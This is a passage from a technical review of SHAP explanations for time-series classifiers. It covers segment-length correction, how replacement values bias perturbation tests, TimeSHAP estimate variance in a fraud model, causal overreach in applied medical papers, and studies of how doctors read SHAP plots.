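The main exception for segmentation was ResNet on the star data, where binary, information-gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation produced very uneven segments. These methods scored worse than the rest when the background was zero and InterpretTime used Gaussian noise based on the whole dataset. They scored better when InterpretTime used the overall mean. The SHAP values were the same in both tests, so only the choice of replacement changed their ranking.

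### Dividing a segment's value by its length

Perturbation tests rank individual time steps, so a segment's SHAP value must be converted into a value for each step. Copying the segment's full value to every step favours long segments.

Suppose a series of 100 steps has one segment of 80 steps with a SHAP value of +0.4, one of 5 steps with +0.3, and 15 remaining steps with zero. If every step receives its segment's full value, the steps add up to 80 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.3 = 33.5 instead of 0.7. This also ranks the steps wrongly for the perturbation test. The first five steps removed come from the long segment, and removing them lowers the output by only 0.025 if the segment's effect is spread evenly.

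Papadeas and colleagues divide each segment's value by its length. Each step then has a value of 0.005 in the long segment and 0.06 in the short one, and the values again add up to 0.7. The test now removes the short segment first, which lowers the output by about 0.3.

In the experiments, the correction raised the scores in the vast majority of cases. The gains were largest on the eye-movement and star data, where segment lengths were most uneven. When segments were equal in length, the correction changed almost nothing, because dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

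The correction can't show which steps within a segment mattered. A waterfall plot with one bar per segment doesn't need the correction, because each bar shows the segment's whole value.

### When the replacement values decide the winner

A perturbation test can favour an explanation just because both use the same replacement values. Suppose a model adds two readings, which are 2 and 3 in the case at hand and average 0 and 2.5 in the training data. The ranking depends on the background:

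| Background for SHAP | First reading | Second reading | Fall if the test inserts zeros | Fall if the test inserts averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Averages | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns show how far the output falls when the test replaces the top-ranked reading. In each test, the larger fall comes from the ranking whose background uses the same replacement values as the test, although both sets of SHAP values are exact.

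This may explain part of Papadeas and colleagues' results on backgrounds. For MiniRocket on GunPoint, the average background scored best on AUC Difference for every segmentation method, while zeros scored best on InterpretTime. AUC Difference replaces values with a class average. When two classes are equally common, the average background lies halfway between their averages, so it resembles the replacement values more than a line of zeros does.

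As InterpretTime corrupted more of each GunPoint series using the average background, the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, then rose again. Accuracy should keep falling if corruption removes information. The original version of InterpretTime trains the classifier on noisy series so that corrupted inputs are more like its training data. Papadeas and colleagues left this step out because it made the non-neural classifiers less accurate, and they suspect that InterpretTime is unreliable without it.

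A background similar to the inserted values doesn't always do better, however. For ResNet on the star data, the zero background did better than the average one when the overall mean was inserted, but worse when local means were. Papadeas and colleagues recommend the average background, which did better in most of the few cases with a clear difference. Using a set of random training examples as the background did slightly better still in preliminary tests but took much longer.

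The replacement can also resemble one of the classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested five attribution methods, including Gradient SHAP, on two neural networks and four datasets. They scored each method by the average gap between two probability curves, one from corrupting the least important readings first and one from corrupting the most important first. A score of zero means the ranking did no better than chance.

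On FordA, a two-class dataset, Gradient SHAP scored 0.149 for the InceptionTime network when zeros replaced the readings. Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the gap between the two classes' average scores, which left 0.000. With classes of equal size, this result is the lower of the two averages, so one class scored about 0.30 and the other about zero.

Baer and colleagues suggest that the classifier associates certain values with one class. If a line of zeros already looks like class 0, replacing parts of a class 0 series with zeros won't change its predicted class, however good the attributions are. The two-signal classifier behaves this way, predicting an 88% chance of not getting worse for an all-zero input. Scoring each class separately with more than one kind of replacement would show the problem.

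*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* later compared this score with the known locations of patterns in eight artificial datasets. Attributions matched the true locations better for class 1 in seven datasets, but the perturbation score was higher for class 0 in six. Correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. The study didn't include SHAP, and a classifier can legitimately use only part of a pattern. Even so, a high perturbation score is poor evidence that an attribution method has found the pattern that distinguishes the classes.

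Kim and Park used feature averages both to compute their GroupSegment-SHAP values and to replace deleted readings in the test. Their method had the highest score on all four real datasets. The other SHAP methods used the same averages where possible, so the comparison among them is reasonably fair, though it would be less fair to a method that doesn't use averages. On one dataset, they also tried zeros and noise instead of averages. Zeros lowered their method's score by 4% and noise lowered it by 5%, but they didn't report how the other methods' scores changed.

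### Attributing to learned shapes

Equal-length cuts can split a heartbeat between two segments. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses shapelets, short shapes that help to tell classes apart. A separate network learns a few shapelets from labelled series. ShapeX slides each one along a new series and marks the stretches that match it well, which become the players in Shapley's formula. To remove a stretch, ShapeX replaces it with a straight line between its two ends, which avoids some of the sudden jumps that make filled-in sequences unrealistic.

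Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX by removing the readings with the lowest scores first. If the explanation is good, accuracy falls slowly, because the important readings are removed last. ShapeX had the best average results across 112 datasets. On two datasets, they replaced the learned segments with equal-length ones, and the results got worse.

This doesn't contradict Papadeas and colleagues. Their seven alternatives look for changes in the data whether or not those changes matter for the class, while ShapeX learns its shapes from the class labels. But those are the true labels, not the classifier's predictions, so if a classifier relies on a quirk in the data that has little to do with the true class, ShapeX may have no segment for it.

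In *CoLaX*, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) observe that the same shape can mean different things in different series. For example, a spike in heart rate may be normal during exercise and worrying at rest. Their method, also called CoLaX, summarises the whole series and uses the summary to strengthen or weaken each match before choosing the segments. It then computes the segments' Shapley values from the classifier's output alone.

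On electrocardiograms with reference annotations, CoLaX had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than ShapeX (0.741 versus 0.723), but ShapeX scored higher on two other measures of agreement. Zhang and colleagues note that the annotated regions are only a proxy for a true explanation. These regions mark what matters medically, and the classifier may use something else.

The maps that CoLaX displays leave out the sign of the Shapley values. Each time step gets the largest absolute Shapley value of any segment that covers it, divided by the largest such value in the series. A segment worth +0.30 and one worth −0.30 therefore look the same. CoLaX doesn't divide the value by the segment's length, so long segments have the advantage described above. ShapeX also uses absolute values in its maps, but it does divide by length. An analyst who wants a waterfall plot from either method needs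 the signed segment values from before this step.

Huang and colleagues describe ShapeX's values as causal, meaning effects on the model's prediction, not on the true outcome. The claim is reasonable in that sense. However, in their case studies they go further and call the highlighted stretches "truly causal", including the part of a finger bone's outline near the growth plate. Altering an outline in a computer can't show what determines a bone's maturity. Zhang and colleagues call their own explanations correlational, even though CoLaX also measures how altered inputs affect the classifier.

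Perturbation tests only measure how sensitive the classifier is to altered inputs, so they cannot show what causes the outcome. If a classifier relies on the hour of a blood test, an attribution method could score very well by ranking that hour first, even though the hour doesn't affect the patient's health.

### Running the same estimate again

Bento and colleagues measured how much TimeSHAP's values for their bank-fraud detector vary between runs because of random sampling. They also tested a pruning algorithm that pools old events into one player.

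The algorithm splits the sequence into an older and a recent part, starting with only the latest event in the recent part. With two players there are just four coalitions, so the older part's exact SHAP value is

½ × [f(older only) − f(neither)] + ½ × [f(both) − f(recent only)]

If its absolute value is below a chosen tolerance, the algorithm stops and pools all the older events. Otherwise it moves one more event into the recent part and repeats the check.

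Pruning takes little computation. Two of the four coalitions are the same at every split, so each new split needs only two new runs of the classifier. A sequence of 139 events needs at most 278 runs, compared with the 32,000 coalitions that Bento and colleagues sampled for each explanation. Pruning that pools i events divides the number of possible coalitions by 2^(i−1).

The main drawback of pruning is lost detail, since the pooled events share one bar. Pruning can also hide important events whose contributions cancel. If one old event contributes about +0.20 and another −0.19, their total of +0.01 is below the tolerance of 0.025 that Bento and colleagues chose, so pruning pools both.

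They tested the algorithm on 1,000 randomly chosen sequences that the model had flagged as fraud, running TimeSHAP ten times at each tolerance. The relative standard deviation is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean:

| Tolerance | Median number of events | Sequences short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
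| 0.005 | 33 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.0075 | 27 | 32.7% | 1.17 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

For sequences of up to about 15 events, 32,000 coalitions cover every possible combination, so repeated runs should agree. Pruning therefore reduces the spread partly by making more sequences short enough for an exact calculation. At a tolerance of 0.05, the remaining spread should come from the 21% of sequences that are still too long.

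A relative measure also exaggerates variation in events that hardly matter. An event with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.002 has a relative standard deviation of 2, but no reader would notice the difference in a plot. Pruning removes many such events, which lowers the measure even if the large bars are no steadier than before.

Still, a spread this large would make the order of bars in a waterfall unreliable. Suppose two events have true values of +0.12 and +0.10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a relative standard deviation of 0.68. The smaller one would rank higher in about 43% of runs. Even with true values of +0.30 and +0.10, the order would be wrong about 18% of the time. A single bar would have the wrong sign in about 7% of runs, or 28% with the unpruned relative standard deviation of 1.71. Large bars probably vary less than this,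 but Bento and colleagues don't report their spread separately.

An analyst can check whether the order of the bars is reliable by repeating the SHAP estimate and drawing each bar's range across runs. If two bars' ranges overlap heavily, their order means little. Halving the sampling error typically takes four times as many samples. Treating each whole signal as one feature often works better, because with 15 or fewer signals the software can evaluate every combination of them, which eliminates the sampling error.

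Only runs with different backgrounds show how much the bars depend on the background. Kim and Park explained one case from each of their four datasets with ten different background sets. Their own method's maps stayed similar, while Kernel SHAP's changed the most. Sampling error may account for some of that change. In their separate speed test, Kernel SHAP used at most 50 sampled coalitions for 896 cells, far too few to estimate a value for each cell. An analyst who repeats the test should first use enough samples for two runs with the same background to agree.

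## How the plots have been used and understood in practice

Bento and colleagues developed TimeSHAP at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, to explain a model that detects bank account takeovers. The data contain about 20 million events. Roughly 70% are logins, 20% are transactions and 10% are enrolments, such as changing a password or logging in on a new device. The model uses an account's history to score each new transaction. On the test data, it detected 79.9% of frauds and wrongly flagged 0.89% of legitimate cases.

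### The flagged transaction and the events before it

Bento and colleagues explained the first transaction that the model flagged in each sequence. On average, that transaction contributed 0.28 to the score, or 41% of it. The four events before it contributed between 0.03 and 0.13 each. Older events contributed about zero on average, but in some sequences an event up to 20 steps back contributed heavily. A method that altered only the flagged transaction would have attributed the whole score to it.

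The average of 41% is a poor guide to individual cases. In one sequence with a score of 0.57, the flagged transaction contributed 0.36 and another transaction four steps earlier contributed 0.17. The amount of the flagged transaction was unusually high, and that single cell accounted for 0.21. In a second sequence, with a score of 0.84, the flagged transaction contributed almost nothing. The table lists that sequence's five latest events by size of contribution, as a waterfall plot would:

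| Event | Kind | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps earlier | Enrolment | +0.48 |
| One step earlier | Transaction | +0.24 |
| Two steps earlier | Transaction | +0.089 |
| Three steps earlier | Login | +0.049 |
| Flagged transaction | Transaction | +0.001 |

These contributions add up to about 0.86, slightly more than the score. The base value can't be negative, so the older events must have lowered the score a little overall. Someone changed the account's settings, then logged in, then made three transactions, a pattern that fraud analysts know from stolen accounts.

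The flagged transaction could be the payment the bank needs to stop, even though a bank employee who saw its SHAP value of +0.001 might conclude that it was harmless. Bento and colleagues explain that the earlier events already gave the model enough information to recognise the account as stolen. This explains why the transaction adds little to the score when it is added last. A SHAP value also averages over orders in which the transaction is added before the enrolment, so either it has little effect in any order or its positive and negative effects cancel. Replacing the enrolment with an average event, then switching the flagged transaction on and off, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

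The +0.48 is also easy to misread as meaning that changing a password puts a client at risk. In a takeover, the thief can change the password because the thief already has access.

An analyst who takes the labels literally in the cell-level explanation of the same sequence might look for a suspicious payment that never took place. The largest cell, at 0.274, combines the most important event with the most important feature, which appears to be the transaction type. But that event was an enrolment, and only transactions have a transaction type. The cell presumably holds a blank or default code, which the model can use as a sign that the event was not a transaction.

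Two features had contributions of zero in every flagged sequence. Bento and colleagues checked the raw data and found that each had the same value throughout. Replacing a constant feature with its average changes nothing, so its contribution would be zero whatever weight the model gave it. The zeros still helped the researchers find two inputs that carried no information.

Fraud analysts agreed that the most important features and events matched known signs of a takeover. This makes it less likely that the model relies on a quirk of the data, but people who expect a pattern can often find one. In the first sequence, for example, a feature of the internet address ranked second, although its value was common in the data. Further inspection showed that the address belonged to a cloud hosting provider, which the experts considered suspicious. The paper doesn't report how often such inspection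 found nothing, and its authors chose which two sequences to present. These examples therefore show that an explanation can be useful, but not how often it misleads.

### From client age to a bias audit

The client's age contributed 0.090 on average, about the same as the event type but much less than the transaction type, which contributed 0.29. Bento and colleagues saw the contribution of age as a possible sign of discrimination. A later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often, although the paper gives no figures for the difference.

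The SHAP values could not have established this without the audit, because their calculation doesn't use the true outcomes. A false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the model flags, so computing it requires knowing which cases were legitimate. Suppose, for simplicity, that age adds 0.09 to every older client's score and that the bank flags scores above 0.50. The same contribution from age would cause no extra false alarms if no legitimate older client would otherwise score between 0.41 and 0.50, but would raise older clients' false-positive rate by two percentage points if 200 out of 10,000 would.

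Averaging over only the flagged sequences also favours positive contributions. Suppose age adds 0.1 to half the clients' scores and subtracts 0.1 from the rest. The average over all clients is zero, but clients whose scores are raised reach the threshold more easily, so the average among flagged clients is positive. A high average contribution among flagged clients is a good reason to investigate a feature, but it does not measure unfairness.

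The audit confirmed that the error rates differed but did not establish why. Older people are more often victims of fraud, and the model might also give them higher scores because of how they use their accounts. Rerunning the model on legitimate older clients with only the age changed would show how many false alarms depend on that input. The audit would still have been needed if age had made a low contribution, since other inputs can act as proxies for age.

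### How applied papers word their findings

Applied papers differ in how clearly they separate a model's behaviour from causes in the world. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) separate the two carefully in *Dual-Tracer Imaging and Deep Learning for Real-Time Prediction of Lymph Node Metastasis*. They filmed a fluorescent dye moving through the lymph nodes of 131 patients during thyroid-cancer surgery, then trained neural networks to predict whether the cancer had spread to nodes further along. Each three-minute video became 150 frames.

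In one model, the two most important inputs were the dye's peak motion at frames 128 and 129, with mean absolute SHAP values of 0.099 and 0.070. Neighbouring frames are so similar that Zhou and colleagues treat the pair as one important stretch of time, about 154 seconds after the injection. This avoids reading meaning into which frame ranks first. The pair's combined importance is at most 0.099 + 0.070 = 0.169, and it reaches that value only if both contributions have the same sign in every patient.

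Zhou and colleagues write that their SHAP findings "indicate association and model dependence, not causality". They suggest that tumours may alter lymph flow, but call this a hypothesis and acknowledge that they did not test what the dye's motion corresponds to in the body.

Rawashdeh, Wang and Herbert (2025), in *Explainable AI in Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Solar Storms*, include no such warning. Their recurrent network predicts whether a solar flare will come with a coronal mass ejection, a burst of plasma from the Sun. They write that positive SHAP values "have a positive effect", which they define as an increase in the predicted probability. The claim is therefore about the model, though the phrase alone could be read as a claim about the Sun.

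Their treatment of correlated inputs is a bigger problem. The top-ranked feature, a measure of magnetic energy, has a correlation of 1 with another input, a measure of electric current. The network could have relied on either, so the ranking is little reason to think that one matters more physically. Rawashdeh and colleagues also plot the SHAP values of the first feature against its own values, colour the dots by the second feature, and interpret the result as an interaction. When two inputs always rise and fall together, the colour adds no information beyond each dot's horizontal position. Showing an interaction would require cases in which one input is high and the other is low.

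A warning in a paper's methods section may not carry over to its discussion. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for multiclass trajectory prediction in cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic syndrome stage*, used data on 2,971 Chinese adults to predict how a syndrome that combines heart, kidney and metabolic disease would develop over four years. Each input was a single measurement from the start of the study, so the model did not analyse sequences. They state in their methods section that SHAP values "are not estimates of causal effects".

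In its discussion, the paper proposes hormonal mechanisms to explain why depressive symptoms and sleep contributed mainly to predictions of rapid worsening. It calls one of these explanations a hypothesis but also refers to the "acute multisystem impact exerted by psychosocial factors", which is causal language. People whose health is already declining may become depressed and sleep badly, and a model trained on their data could produce the same SHAP values.

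The most important feature in that study was disease stage at the start, and a low stage contributed strongly to predictions of rapid worsening. Read causally, this would mean that having milder disease makes patients worsen faster. Much of the pattern comes from how the study defined the outcome. Rapid worsening means rising by at least two stages, which is impossible for someone who starts at stage 3 on a scale that ends at 4. Among people who started at stage 0, 51% worsened rapidly. Zhang and colleagues point out this constraint, but they also suggest that patients at higher stages may improve because they receive more intensive treatment.

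### Looking for predictors that doctors can change

In *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress*, Wang, Bai and Jin (2026) set out to use SHAP plots to identify "potentially modifiable predictors" in patients on ventilators. They trained a recurrent network to predict delirium and diaphragm weakness, using records from more than 20,000 patients and ultrasound videos for some of them.

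The top predictor of a weak diaphragm was its thickening fraction, which measures how much the muscle thickens during a breath. This input is also part of the model's target, because the study defines a weak diaphragm as one with a thickening fraction below 20% or a movement of less than 10 millimetres on either side. A score for the depth of sedation was among the top predictors of delirium, and it also appears in one of the study's criteria for delirium. The high SHAP values are unsurprising in both cases and are little evidence of what caused the condition.

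Exposure to the sedative midazolam was another leading predictor of delirium, and Wang and colleagues suggest that adjusting sedation may be a "potentially modifiable leverage point". They could be right, since doctors already recognise deep and prolonged sedation as a risk. But doctors also give sedatives to agitated patients, some of whom are already delirious, so a high dose can be a result of delirium as well as a cause. Wang and colleagues later acknowledge that their model doesn't prove that changing any one factor would alter the outcome.

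A variable can be modifiable and predictive without influencing the outcome. To find out whether less midazolam would prevent delirium, researchers would need to compare sedation strategies, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them.

### Why agreement between hospitals is not evidence of causation

In *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) used pulse oximeter waveforms to train a neural network to distinguish the hours before doctors recognised a stroke from earlier hours in the same patient. They report that their SHAP rankings agreed across two groups of patients, 176 in intensive care and 154 emergency patients at a different hospital.

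The network used 17 features of each pulse. The time from the start of a pulse to its peak was among the features with the largest mean absolute SHAP values. The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.865, where 1 means an identical order. The direction of the relationship between a feature's values and its SHAP values matched for 15 of the 17 features.

Some of this agreement was built into the design. Ding and colleagues trained the network on the first group and applied it unchanged to the second, and they used background data from the first group for both. For a linear model in which input i has weight w(i), the input's importance would be

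mean |φ(i)| = |w(i)| × mean |x(i) − background average of x(i)|

The weights and background averages are the same for both groups, so the ranking changes only if some inputs are distributed differently. The actual network is not linear, but its SHAP values don't depend on the patients' outcomes either, so the ranking could look much the same in a third group where nobody had a stroke.

Training a separate model on each group would better test whether the same features predict stroke in both. Even then, agreement would only show that the two hospitals' data contain similar associations, and non-causal associations can recur across hospitals. In this study, the windows labelled as warnings always came later than the stable windows from the same patient. Anything that drifts over a hospital stay, such as the effects of medication or the position of the sensor, could therefore help separate the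 two kinds of window in both groups.

The stroke may also have changed the pulse. Ding and colleagues describe blood flow and pressure as "both a cause and a consequence of stroke". They note that in the hours before recognition, the emergency patients' strokes had more often already begun but not yet been diagnosed. The same ranking could therefore come partly from changes before a stroke in one hospital and partly from changes after it in the other.

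A tidy ranking doesn't show that the model predicts well, either, because SHAP would produce an equally orderly beeswarm for a model that had learned almost nothing about strokes. For the intensive-care patients, the network's F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of warning windows that the model caught, was 0.941. But at least 88% of the windows in each diagnostic group were warning windows, so labelling every window as a warning would give an F1 of about 0.94. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that the network separated the windows poorly in a stricter analysis that put all of a patient's records in either the training data or the test data.

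The table rewords the main findings of three studies as statements about the model and gives a test of the corresponding causal claim.

| Study | Statement about the model | Test of a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Depressive symptoms and sleep contributed mainly to predictions of rapid worsening. | Treat depression or poor sleep in a randomly chosen group and compare later disease stages. |
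| Wang and colleagues | Midazolam exposure contributed strongly to the predicted risk of delirium. | Assign patients at random to different sedation strategies. |
| Ding and colleagues | The network relied on the timing of the pulse's peak in both groups. | Change the pulse's timing with a treatment and compare how many strokes follow. |

The last test may be impractical or unethical, and a drug that alters the pulse would also affect the circulation in other ways. These problems make the causal claim harder to establish, but the SHAP ranking is no stronger as evidence for it as a result.

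### How readers respond to the explanations

Readers can misinterpret the plots even when a paper is carefully worded. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few participants could accurately describe what the plots displayed. Familiarity with SHAP may have grown since then, but the study shows why users' understanding should be tested rather than inferred from their trust.

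Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, tested how doctors use such explanations. Ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors each assessed ten real patients who had received immunotherapy. They predicted whether the treatment would control the disease (shrink the cancer or keep it stable) and which of five ranges the patient's survival would fall into. They did this first without help, then with the output of simple statistical models and SHAP plots for the individual patient and for the patients overall.

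| Measure | Without the tool | With predictions and SHAP plots |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for disease control | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy for disease control | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Correct survival range | 16.5% | 22.5% |
| Agreement between specialists and other doctors on disease control (kappa) | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with controlled disease whom the doctors identified correctly, rose substantially, and the increases in sensitivity and accuracy were both statistically significant. But 65 of the 100 patients had controlled disease, so a doctor who called every patient's disease controlled would have had an accuracy of 0.65 and a sensitivity of 1. The reported figures imply that, without the tool, the doctors recognised only about 29% of the patients whose disease was not controlled, and about 24% with it. For survival, a random choice among the five ranges would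 be right 20% of the time.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The rise from 0.11 to 0.48 means that the doctors' answers became more alike, as one would expect when both groups see the same advice, whether or not it is correct.

The doctors adopted the tool's suggestion about disease control in 74.5% of cases when it was correct. When it was wrong, the specialists still followed it 72.2% of the time and the other doctors 63.6%. If the SHAP plots had helped the specialists recognise bad predictions, the 72.2% should have been much further below 74.5%. The difference between the specialists and the other doctors could easily be due to chance in a study of this size.

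Prelaj and colleagues conclude that explainable AI can support doctors' decisions. The doctors received the predictions and the plots together, so the results are evidence about the whole tool. The predictions alone might have produced the same improvement, and some of the improvement could have come from the doctors looking at each patient a second time. The measures in the table don't show whether a doctor could explain what a bar meant, or whether anyone mistook a contribution for the effect of a treatment.

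### Measuring understanding separately from trust

The two-signal classifier shows how a study could measure understanding directly. Its waterfall plot has a bar of +0.4 for cell a1, the patient's heart rate at the first step. Researchers could show readers this plot and ask three questions:

| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the plot attribute to a1? | +0.4 in log-odds | The reader can't read the bar or the scale. |
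| How far would the log-odds fall if someone reset a1 to 0 and reran the classifier? | The plot doesn't show this. (The fall is 1.2.) | The reader treats the bar as the effect of one change to the input. |
| Would slowing the patient's heart at step 1 have reduced the danger? | Neither the plot nor the classifier can show this. | The reader treats the bar as an effect in the world. |

A reader could answer the first question correctly and get the other two wrong. Asking readers how useful or trustworthy they found the plot would not reveal those mistakes, and readers who misread a bar as a treatment's benefit might find the plot especially useful.

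To separate the influence of the plot from that of the prediction, researchers could randomly assign readers to three groups. One would see only the prediction, another would also see the correct SHAP plot, and the third would see the prediction and a plot of the same design with the contributions attached to the wrong inputs. If the second and third groups were equally confident and willing to follow the prediction, having a plot would be increasing their trust regardless of its content. Including some wrong predictions would show whether the correct plot helps readers reject them.

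Such a study should also use plots from sequence models. Each patient in the lung-cancer study had one value for each of nine clinical and blood features, so the doctors never had to interpret a bar that combined 60 readings. Someone who reads ordinary SHAP plots well could still miss that positive and negative attributions within a signal cancel out, or assume that a dot's colour describes the whole recording.
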